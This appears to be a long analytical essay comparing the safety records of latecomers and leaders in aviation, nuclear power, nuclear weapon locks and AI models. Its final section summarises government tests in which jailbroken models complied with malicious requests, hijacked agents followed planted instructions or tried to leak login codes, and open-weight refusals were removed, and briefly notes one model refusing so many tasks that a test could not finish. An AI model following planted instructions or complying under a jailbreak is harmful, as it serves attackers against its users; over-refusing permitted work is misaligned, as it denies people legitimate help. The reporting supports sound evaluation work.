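These rates are crude, because the accidents include those of corporate jets and military transports while the flights are only those of airlines. This inflates the rate for the United States in particular. But the difference between Qatar and Sudan is too large for such problems to explain. Hofstede scored the Arab countries as a single group, so eleven of the 68 countries have identical cultural scores, yet their accident rates differ almost fiftyfold. Something other than power distance, at least as he measured it, must explain that. Income is an obvious candidate. Terrain and airport equipment may matter too, but the model includes neither directly.

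### Silent crews elsewhere

Deference in the cockpit is dangerous, but it is not specific to Korea. In 1977 a Dutch captain began his take-off at Tenerife while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, but the captain brushed the question aside, and 583 people died in the collision. The Netherlands has a power distance score of 38. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 serious accidents in which American airline crews had made mistakes, and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another adequately in 31 of them.

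In *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines*, Greenspun (2009), an airline transport pilot, blames the first officers' lack of experience, an explanation more closely tied to adopting aviation late. American pilots usually fly small aircraft or commuter airliners for thousands of hours before a major airline hires them. A country with little private flying has no such pool of experienced pilots, so its airlines have to put recent graduates into large jets. The first officer at Stansted had about 1,400 hours, fewer than 200 of them on the 747. But the one at Guam had more than 4,000, so inexperience, like culture, does not explain every case.

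Albright points to a narrower weakness in training, that Korean pilots had trouble landing without an electronic glide slope. Pilots had to approach without one at Guam, and again at San Francisco in July 2013, when an Asiana Boeing 777 came in too low and too slowly in clear weather and hit a sea wall, killing three passengers. The crash revived interest in Gladwell's theory (National Geographic, 2013). There was some evidence for the theory, since the pilot flying told investigators he had felt that only his instructor had the authority to abandon the landing. But he was also new to the 777 and had misunderstood its automatic throttle.

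### The record after the reforms

Barnett at first suspected culture because his middle group of countries, which includes South Korea, had almost the same scores for power distance and individualism as the poorest countries. But South Korean airlines had no passenger deaths in 2008–12. Barnett considered it statistically unfair to them to extend the period to include the San Francisco crash, but even when he did, their risk since the start of 2008 was below 1 in 75 million by either of his measures, and no group of countries did better. A nation's habits of deference could hardly have changed that much in a decade.

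Five good years could be luck, because even at the middle group's earlier risk of 1 in 2 million flights, South Korea would have had roughly a 40% chance of avoiding a fatal crash in that time. The longer record is stronger evidence. Between the Stansted crash and December 2024, South Korean airlines made at least six million flights, by a rough count, and the only passengers killed in their crashes were the three at San Francisco. At the old risk, we would expect about three full crashes over that many flights, with about a 5% chance of none.

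Korean Air's recovery counts strongly against the idea that a country's culture permanently sets its accident rate. It counts less against Gladwell, who described the recovery himself and thought the airline had succeeded by confronting its culture. His explanation is difficult to test because the airline changed its managers, instructors, language rules and promotion system within a few years, while also replacing older aircraft. The improvement would look the same if better simulator training had caused nearly all of it and the switch to English had caused none.

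### Jeju Air

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 struck birds near Muan airport, landed on its belly, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. South Korean airlines had carried about a billion passengers since the start of 2008, so the crash raised the average risk of death per passenger over that period to roughly 1 in 6 million.

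The official investigation has not reached a conclusion. Investigators planned to publish their final report in June 2026, but Herald Business (2026) reported on 1 December that the results are now due in June 2027. Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed, investigation* (2025) describes an unpublished update from July 2025, which confirmed that birds had damaged both engines. Nineteen seconds after the strike, the crew shut down the left engine, which was less damaged. The right one was still producing enough power to fly. The update did not explain the crew's choice, and the pilots' union disputes the suggestion that the left engine was working properly.

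Nothing made public so far shows that a junior pilot kept quiet. The flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the crash, so the question may never be settled. Korean crews are not the only ones to shut down the wrong engine. A British crew did it near Kegworth in 1989, and 47 people died. Some of the cabin crew had seen flames coming from the engine the pilots left running, but nobody told the pilots.

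The concrete structure supporting the landing antennas was there long before the crew made any decision. International standards require such supports to break on impact. Reuters' *Jeju Air crash victims could have all survived without concrete barrier, lawmaker* (2026) describes a simulation, commissioned by the investigation board, in which the aircraft would have slid about 770 metres and stopped without the structure. Everyone might then have survived. The simulation is not an official finding on the cause, but the transport ministry has acknowledged that the structure failed to meet the standard, according to *South Korea admits concrete mound in Jeju Air crash was unsafe* (Nelson, 2026). Six other South Korean airports had similar structures.

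The ministry's conduct resembles the country's nuclear scandals more than anything Gladwell describes. Within two days of the crash, it told journalists that the antennas complied with the rules. Police have since referred seven of its officials to prosecutors for falsifying documents. According to *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026), someone at a meeting had warned that the structure might break the rules and urged caution, but the ministry issued the statement anyway. Police called this an organised cover-up, though they found no message ordering one. The courts have yet to test the accusation, but if it is true, someone did speak up and the people in charge ignored the warning.

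The crash is therefore poor evidence that Korean pilots have gone back to their old habits, but it does show that an airline's reforms do not extend to the ministry that oversees airports. 이데일리's *제주항공 참사 이듬해에도 증원 ‘0’…항공안전감독관 4년간 제자리* (2026) reports that the ministry had added no safety inspector posts by the year after the crash. The ministry had issued more than 2,200 corrective orders and recommendations to airlines since 2022, but it was hard to tell whether the airlines had fixed the problems on time.

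### Changing an organisation without changing the country

Korean Air remained very hierarchical outside the cockpit. In December 2014 the chairman's daughter, then a vice-president of the airline, objected to how a flight attendant in New York had served her macadamia nuts. She had the aircraft return to the gate and ordered the chief purser off. The captain complied, and managers later pressed the crew to lie to government investigators. Yet by then the airline had been flying safely for fifteen years, so it had evidently become safe without abolishing deference. It needed first officers to say "go around" in time and captains to do it.

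An organisation can teach a narrow habit like this one by rehearsing the exact words in a simulator, giving the first officer formal authority to take control, and failing a captain who ignores a warning. In experiments and training evaluations, crew resource management training has generally improved pilots' attitudes and their teamwork in simulators. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Enomoto and Geisler recommend such training as a remedy for cultural barriers but did not test it.

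The training also has to suit the pilots who take it. Merritt concluded from her survey that one course would not work everywhere, and the British investigators of the Stansted crash recommended that Korean Air adapt imported material to Korean culture. Where a course that tells young pilots to treat the captain as an equal fails, a course that teaches them it is their duty to warn the captain may succeed. National culture may therefore affect how to teach safety more than whether people can learn it.

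Greenberg could make the training affect pilots' careers because the airline had given him control of flight operations. Foreign instructors could design the course and run the simulator, but they lacked that authority. A first officer who has just contradicted a captain will watch what happens at the next round of promotions, and an outside adviser usually has no say in who gets promoted.

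## What happened when help was withheld

Korean Air might have recovered without its foreign instructors, and we can't know whether it would have. The closest we can get to an experiment is a case in which a helper leaves for reasons unrelated to safety. When the FAA downgrades a country after a run of crashes, some improvement is likely anyway. But Canada stopped helping a Pakistani reactor in 1976 because of nuclear weapons, not the way the reactor was run, so a later change in the reactor's record is more likely to reflect the loss of help.

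### Sanctions and industrial accidents

McLean and Whang (2020), in *Do sanctions spell disaster*, found that economic sanctions increased accident damage only in countries that were not democracies. They compare sanctions to a recession. Firms use their plants less, which leaves fewer chances for accidents, but they also earn less and cut costs, including spending on safety. McLean and Whang expected the cuts to matter more, so that accidents would do more damage. They also argued that governments can prevent this by enforcing safety rules, and that democratic governments have more reason to do so because voters can remove them.

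Total accident damage can stay the same even as safety declines, because it equals the amount of activity times the damage per unit of activity. For example, if sanctions cut a country's industrial output by 10% and total damage stayed the same, damage per unit of output would rise by 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). The finding for democracies is therefore compatible with some decline in safety.

Many countries under sanctions are also at war or in an economic crisis, either of which could itself cause accidents. Broad sanctions mostly take away money, whereas an operator that loses its vendor loses parts, drawings and advice.

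### Karachi after the Canadians left

Canadian General Electric built Pakistan's first power reactor, a 137-megawatt plant near Karachi, under a turnkey contract. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, writes that Pakistan had no part in designing or building the plant. Canada's state nuclear company had promised support for the reactor's whole life. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and Canada began demanding stricter guarantees from its customers. Pakistan would not open its entire nuclear programme to inspection, and at the end of 1976, four years after the plant entered service, Canada cut off fuel, spare parts and technical help.

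The averages below come from yearly figures that Mian reproduces. The limit on a worker's radiation dose was 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year.

| Period | Outside help | Average energy availability | Average dose per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–76 | Full Canadian support | 43% | 5.7 mSv |
| 1977–80 | None from the vendor, and fuel ran short | 15% | 4.3 mSv |
| 1981–89 | Very little, but Pakistan made its own fuel | 20% | 4.2 mSv |
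| 1990–97 | Limited help with safety | 38% | about 3 mSv (three years' data) |

Availability fell soon after the Canadians left and nearly doubled after some of them returned. Mian, a critic of the plant, stresses that it never ran well, and even in its best year, 1974, availability reached only 53%. But the figures understate the operators' performance. Hussain, a member of the plant's staff, explains in the review *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant* that for about fifteen years the city's small grid could not take the reactor's full output. From 1989 to 1993 the Pakistani regulator also limited the reactor to about 60% of capacity because one of its fuel channels had sagged.

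Hussain counts 280 outages in 23 years and blames them mainly on the lack of vendor support, which kept workers from replacing many parts on schedule. As a plant manager, Hussain has reason to blame an embargo, but the figures Mian gives also fit a shortage of parts better than a shortage of skill. Equipment failures caused an average of 1,243 unplanned outage hours a year, while human error caused only 83.

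The staff replaced much of what they had lost. They produced a test batch of fuel within two years and were running the reactor on Pakistani fuel by 1980. They spent 15 person-years rewriting the software of the control computers. When the jaws of the refuelling machine cracked in 1988, the regulator kept the reactor shut until the staff had made and tested new ones. Hussain calls the embargo "a blessing in disguise". But he also says the plant could not replace or copy the special seals in valves used to shut down the reactor, because it had no spares or drawings. The staff had opened only one of these valves for inspection, and only once.

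It is harder to tell whether the reactor became more dangerous. Workers' average dose did not rise during the embargo, but an idle reactor also exposes people less. The worst known overexposures came earlier, in the plant's first five years, when 64 workers took in at least twice the permitted amount of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The plant had Canadian support for nearly all of that time. The most serious known event of the isolated years was in 1989, when a hose burst and the plant lost 40 tons of heavy water, almost a third of its supply. Mian cites a claim that the operator had covered up earlier large spills. Nobody has reported any melted fuel, but a single small reactor could easily have avoided that by luck.

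Chernobyl changed foreign attitudes. The IAEA had sent a review team in 1985, before the accident. In 1989 the plant joined WANO and an information exchange run by the owners of Canadian-designed reactors. In 1990 Canada agreed to help again, but only through the IAEA and only with safety measures the agency had recommended. Canadian specialists inspected the fuel channels and supervised the Pakistani crew who removed the sagging one. In November 1994, twenty WANO reviewers spent two weeks at the plant.

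### India builds alone

Canada also stopped helping India, leaving a second reactor in Rajasthan half built. India finished the reactor itself and then built more to the same basic design. Mian lists the lifetime availability of nearly every reactor of this type through 1997, which allows a comparison between countries that lost Canadian help and those that kept it.

| Reactors | First chain reaction | Canadian help after 1976 | Lifetime energy availability |
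|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering 1–4, Canada | 1971–73 | Yes | 61–70% |
| Karachi, Pakistan | 1971 | None until about 1990 | 29% |
| Rajasthan 1, India | 1972 | None until about 1990 | 23% |
| Rajasthan 2 and six later Indian reactors | 1980–95 | None until about 1990 | 46–71% |
| Wolsong 1, South Korea, and Embalse, Argentina | 1982–83 | Yes | 85–86% |

South Korea and Argentina were also latecomers, but they accepted Canada's terms and kept its support. Their reactors ran better than Canada's older ones, but were also larger and of a newer design, so support doesn't explain all of the difference. The two isolated reactors from the early 1970s, Karachi and Rajasthan 1, did far worse than Canadian reactors of the same age. Nuclear Engineering International (2012) found Karachi still slightly ahead of Rajasthan 1 after forty years. India's later reactors did better, and one at Kaiga ran for 962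 days without stopping between 2016 and 2018, then a world record. India evidently took decades to learn to run reactors without a vendor.

India's worst known nuclear accident happened at Narora, in Uttar Pradesh, early on 31 March 1993. Two blades broke off the first reactor's turbine, which then shook itself apart. *A rotten core*, Himal Southasian's review of M. V. Ramana's book on Indian nuclear power, describes how escaping hydrogen caught fire, leaking oil fed the flames, and the plant lost power as smoke filled the control room. The blackout lasted 17 hours, according to an entry in the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's accident database that matches Narora but does not name the plant. The reactor had shut down, but its fuel still needed cooling, so operators used diesel fire pumps to feed water to the steam generators. Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped.

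Water circulated through the core without pumps, as the plant's designers had intended. The fire took two hours to control and three more to put out, a delay that the regulator called a "severe safety lapse", according to Down To Earth's *Narora fire*.

Critics of India's nuclear industry say that a warning about the turbine blades arrived before the fire, which would rule out the most obvious way isolation could have caused the accident. They rely largely on A. Gopalakrishnan, who became head of the regulator a few months after the fire. In his account, the foreign company that designed the turbine told the Indian manufacturer in 1989 that blades of this kind were cracking elsewhere. The manufacturer then sent the operator drawings for a modification, but the operator did nothing until after the fire. The correspondence is not public, so the operator may have had a better reason for not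 acting than his account suggests.

The operator had also had turbine blades break at its own Madras plant in 1988, in another part of the turbine, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India*. It had no spare rotor, so it ran the unit at reduced power without the affected row of blades. When it checked the same turbine after Narora, it found fine cracks at the roots of several last-stage blades.

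The blackout also happened because main and backup power cables ran close together, so one fire disabled both. India could have learned of this danger from published sources. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama had demonstrated it in 1975, and American regulators had published rules for separating cables. Countries with good access to suppliers made similar mistakes. At Vandellòs in Spain, a turbine failure in 1989 started a hydrogen and oil fire that damaged the cooling system of a French-supplied reactor. The Indian and Spanish accidents were both rated level 3 on INES.

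Narora is therefore weak evidence that withholding information causes accidents. India may instead have lacked an outsider to ask why nobody had acted on the drawings. India's regulator reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also oversaw the nuclear programme, so the democratic pressure that McLean and Whang describe had little chance to work.

### Airlines without spare parts

The United States has restricted sales of aircraft and parts to Iran for most of the years since the 1979 revolution. The restrictions also cover European aircraft with enough American components. Iranian airlines kept old Western jets flying with parts from intermediaries and used Soviet-designed aircraft for much of the rest of their fleets.

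In 2008–17 about 300 people died in crashes of Iranian airliners. The airlines carried roughly 150 million passengers, so the risk was about one death per 500,000 boardings. Barnett estimated one per 1.2 million over the same period for his third group of countries, which includes Iran. But more than half of the deaths on Iranian airliners came from one crash, of a Caspian Airlines Tupolev in July 2009. Without it, Iran's risk would have been close to the group's average.

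About three quarters of the dead were on Soviet-designed aircraft, whose parts did not come from America. The sanctions could still have contributed, because Iran would probably have replaced these aircraft with Boeings and Airbuses if it could have. This link is less direct than a shortage of parts, and it depends on choices that Iranian airlines and regulators made. American officials could also license parts needed for flight safety, and in 2014, during the nuclear negotiations, they let Boeing and General Electric supply some.

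Russia lost access to Western aircraft, parts and maintenance within weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022. The FAA moved the country to Category 2 that April. Many people expected crashes to follow, but so far deaths have not risen:

| | 2018–21 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers on Russian airlines | about 420 million | about 420 million |
| Deaths in airliner crashes | about 145 | about 50 |

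These rough counts exclude helicopters, private flights and aircraft without passengers. The deaths came from so few crashes that the drop in deaths could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the deaths in the later period came in July 2025, when an Antonov turboprop almost fifty years old crashed near Tynda in Russia's Far East. As in Iran, the victims were on a Soviet-designed aircraft, so Western sanctions had not deprived it of Western parts, though the lack of modern replacements may have kept it in service.

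Journalists have counted more engine failures and other incidents on Russian aircraft since 2022. Their counts depend on which incidents become public and how interested editors are, and Barnett's work gives little reason to think that minor incidents predict deaths. Some Russian airlines also grounded jets whose engines they could not service, which is the reduction in activity that McLean and Whang expect.

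Russia and Iran differ mostly in how long they have faced shortages. Russia entered 2022 with a fairly young Western fleet, its own aircraft industry and enough jets to strip for parts. Iran's fleet has been aging for more than four decades. If shortages cause harm slowly, four years of Russian data are too few to show it.

### Locks for other countries' nuclear weapons

Jeffrey Ding, who also studied China's reactors and airlines, examines a harder case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), where the country that needs help is a rival with nuclear weapons. He asks why the United States shared devices that prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with some nuclear states and refused to share them with others.

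| Recipient | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Shared |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Complex | Withheld |

The best-known device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own once they knew the principle, and the Americans could explain that principle in conversations and even in a public speech. Later locks are built deep into the weapon's mechanism. To fit one, engineers have to know how that particular weapon arms itself, how an intruder might try to bypass the lock, and which faults would leave the weapon useless when its owner wants it.

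Ding argues that much of this is tacit knowledge, so scientists from both sides have to work together for years to pass it on. They will do that, he says, only if they trust one another with sensitive details. American and Russian weapons scientists had built such trust. The heads of the American laboratories visited their Russian counterparts in February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, and scientists from the two countries began joint experiments before their governments signed an agreement on warhead safety in 1994.

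Contacts with Chinese laboratories were less extensive, and they collapsed at the end of the 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American weapon designs. Yet Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, remembers China as a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States as eager to resume scientific work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. He took part in the cooperation himself, so he may remember more goodwill than the two governments felt.

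One rival explanation is proliferation risk. Advice about locks could reveal how American weapons work or help a new nuclear state deploy its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids helping any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons, which made American lawyers wary of assisting Pakistan. China is one of the five, so that legal problem did not apply to it, but the fear of espionage did.

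Another explanation is that presidents don't want to have to justify to Congress why they helped a rival with its warheads. This fits the refusal to help China after the Tiananmen killings and the spying accusations. It fits the Soviet case badly, because the United States shared the idea of the lock with Moscow in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, when helping the Soviets would have been very unpopular.

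The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal, with equipment such as night-vision goggles and detectors, but had not shared its advanced locks. The two governments managed the simple transfers but not the complex one, though the politics between them were the same. Pakistan's officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. This supports Ding's emphasis on trust, but proliferation risk would also explain the difference, since goggles reveal nothing about a warhead.

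Four cases cannot fully separate these explanations. Trust between scientists tends to grow when governments get along, and trusting a foreign weapons scientist partly means believing he will not misuse what he learns. Of the three, only Ding's account explains why a government that decides to share may still fail. But much of what the Karachi plant lacked was parts and drawings, which trust between engineers could not have replaced.

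### When help keeps a dangerous plant running

The Canadian campaign group CCNR drew the opposite lesson from Karachi and Rajasthan. It argued that India and Pakistan would probably have had to close the reactors there without Canadian cooperation, so refusing to help would have been a powerful sanction. Canada's regulator came close to this view in 1992, when it advised the government that continuing to operate the Karachi reactor was "imprudent". Canada still helped with a project that Pakistan hoped would add ten years to the reactor's 30-year design life. The operator finally shut it down on 1 August 2021, according to *Nuclear Power Is Not Just Economics*.

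Whether help reduced the total risk depends on what Pakistan would have done without it. Suppose Pakistan would have closed the reactor at the end of its design life in 2002. With Canadian help, the reactor ran until 2021, which meant 28 years of operation after 1993 instead of nine. In that case, help lowered the total chance of an accident only if it made each year more than three times as safe (28 ÷ 9 = 3.1). Any improvement was a gain if Pakistan would have run the reactor until 2021 anyway, but help could only add risk if Pakistan would have closed it in 1993. A later accident could also have harmed more people, because Karachi grew from 3.5 million people in 1972 to about 10 million in 1998.

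Pakistan had strong reasons to keep its only reactor running. Closing it would have cost about twice as much as the $32 million safety project, and Mian suspects that the atomic energy commission also feared for its budget. The staff had already run the plant for more than a decade without the vendor, though the commission admitted that by then it could not deal with the ageing equipment alone. Without Canadian help, theplant would most likely have run for several more years at reduced power with worse equipment. At Rajasthan, Indian engineers replaced all the fuel channels of the second reactor themselves in the 1990s, so refusing to help would probably not have closed that reactor.

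Withholding help slowed the nuclear power programmes of both India and Pakistan. India had hoped to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had less than 3,000. Pakistan did not get a second power reactor until China finished one at Chashma in 2000. Withholding help did not stop either country from developing nuclear weapons, the concern that had led Canada to leave, and both tested several in May 1998. Mian raises the possibility that technology imported for the Karachi plant's safety could have helped Pakistan build its plutonium reactor at Khushab, which used heavy water and the same kind of fuel as the Karachi plant, but he offers no evidence that it did.

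The case for withholding help is stronger where the helper can offer something the recipient country values more than the dangerous plant. The European Union could offer membership in return for closing eight Soviet-designed reactors, but Canada had nothing comparable to offer Pakistan. In aviation, sanctions on Iran did not ground its airlines, and passengers who had no say in Iranian foreign policy bore the extra risk.

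Canada tried to avoid the choice by helping only with safety. This became difficult when the operator wanted to replace worn parts in the refuelling machine. The machine holds back the reactor's hot, pressurised coolant while it changes the fuel, so the operator considered the parts a matter of safety. The Canadian government had not agreed by the time Hussain wrote, and the new parts would certainly also have helped the reactor produce more electricity.

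## Are the models of AI followers less safe?

AI followers trail the leaders by months, whereas latecomers to nuclear power and aviation started decades after the pioneers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American ones. The leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the strongest followers are Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The best-known European follower is France's Mistral.

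Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that AI accidents were most likely in China. They compared the danger to Chernobyl, a disaster that an authoritarian government mishandled while most people were more worried about nuclear war. Similar fears about China's reactors and airlines have so far not come true, though those about its chemical plants have. There is now some direct evidence about AI, because outsiders can test the models.

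### Tests by the United States and Britain

Developers train their models to refuse to help with crimes such as fraud and hacking. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets the model to answer anyway. Attackers can also hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by planting instructions in something the agent reads. A hijacked agent follows those instructions instead of its user's.

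In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one test, agents running DeepSeek's R1 tried to leak login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

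CAISI has since published four more reports on Chinese models, but they mostly measure what the models can do.

| Report | Model | Capability | Tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American models | Jailbreaks and hijacking |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Behind GPT-5 | None |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 | None |
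| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to GPT-5.2 | Jailbreaks and hijacking |
| July 2026, with Britain | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Above GLM-5.2 in hacking | Only whether it refused hacking tasks |

GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models had. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model when it worked as an agent handling email, calendars and documents. It held out against an automated system that kept searching for new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

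GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software without any stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. More refusals are not always better, since people who defend networks need help with many of the same tasks. But GLM-5.2 seems better at recognising requests that sound criminal than at recognising dangerous work.

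*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, but that it was worse at them than the best American models. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did not manage to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. However, the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards. A criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards, so the weaker Chinese model could be more useful to him.

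### A rival government as the examiner

The US government has a stake in these results. When NIST published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) cites CAISI's work to argue that the United States should go on the offensive against Chinese developers. It calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", a stronger claim than CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 support.

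There are still reasons to trust the measurements. CAISI describes its methods, and it reproduced some of the developers' own capability scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro to check that it was running the models properly. It also reported that GLM-5.2 had improved, which an evaluator trying to discredit a rival would have no reason to invent.

Chinese testers have found serious weaknesses too. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It judged two to be high risk and nine medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), from a Beijing institute, reports how often jailbreaks succeeded against several Chinese models:

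| Model | Developer | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 9.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0.7% |

DeepSeek released two V3.2 models at the same time, and one was almost five times as easy to jailbreak as the other. Moonshot cut the jailbreak success rate on its models from 18% to under 1% in about half a year. A buyer can therefore infer little about how well a model resists jailbreaks from its nationality or from a 2025 test of the same company's previous model.

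### Open weights

Some of the difference between Chinese and American models comes from how developers release them. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can screen requests with a separate filter, watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers lose these options permanently once they publish the weights. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model. In UK AISI's tests, safeguards barely hindered the testers.

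CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a user would run it after downloading it, but left the American models' filters on. That comparison is right for a company choosing between the models, or for anyone worried about criminals using them, but it doesn't fairly test whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. To test that, we should compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

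*aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist jailbreaks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 99, the larger gpt-oss model scored 92, the smaller one scored 88, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 52. Qwen3.5 did slightly better than Claude 4.5, the best closed model in the test, and far better than Google's Gemini 3, which scored 70.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, measures how much more often a model gives unsafe answers under attack than normally. The average increase across all models was 7.6 percentage points. For gpt-oss the increase was 3.3 points, while Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. A small increase does not prove that a model is safe, because a model that already answers most harmful questions has little room to get worse.

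On this fairer comparison, the best Chinese models of 2026 resist jailbreaks about as well as American ones. But a company whose model is not the best has reason to publish its weights, because giving the model away can attract users. If being behind leads developers to choose open weights, it makes misuse easier, even where their training is just as good.

### Models of equal capability

These are same-year comparisons. For a same-stage comparison we need pairs of equally capable models, and CAISI's method for measuring capability helps to find them. It treats models like students sitting an exam, and assumes that

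probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from many models' results, then puts the models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

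Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and gpt-oss, make a good comparison because they were about equally capable in CAISI's figures. R1-0528 was better at graduate-level science questions (81% against 71%), gpt-oss was better at hacking challenges (50% against 36%), and they were nearly level at fixing software. Ticong reports that when jailbroken, the American models, which included gpt-oss, complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests, and DeepSeek's complied with 95 to 100%. DeepSeek had done much less to make its models refuse. Neither capability nor open weights can explain the gap, unless CAISI left gpt-oss out of the jailbreak test.

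The *aiXamine* scores are more favourable. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 52, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, scored 51. R1 was more capable than GPT-4o, so DeepSeek was still behind where OpenAI had been in safety at the same stage, but only a little.

The most closely matched pair for 2026 is GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had similar hacking skills. In CAISI's security and safeguards tests, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, which included Opus 4.6. But the American models had their filters on, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from training. Testing Opus 4.6 without its filters would settle that, but only Anthropic can allow it.

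Resistance to jailbreaks seems to have spread to followers quickly, perhaps partly because leading companies publish some of their methods. Just Security also says that Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models. If so, the Chinese models may pick up some of the American models' refusals along with their skills.

### Ratings of developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, rates the companies instead of their models. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June. The grades for current harms cover the models' results on safety tests as well as matters such as privacy, past incidents and military use.

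| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | No |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | No |
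| Mistral | France | F | F | F | No |

The three leaders have the best grades, which fits the idea that followers are less careful. A company's home country explains less of the difference in grades. Mistral came last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws, and two Chinese companies scored higher than the American company xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba also did better than Meta on current harms. But both got an F in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities before release and letting outsiders check the work. They also failed in existential safety, which covers preparing for extreme risks from future AI, as did every other company outside the top three.

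The ranking partly measures openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the top five, and answering it is one of the 37 things the experts considered. The institute admits that it often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. A leading company with many customers abroad also has more reason to publish a safety policy in English. The leaders' policies have also become weaker. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

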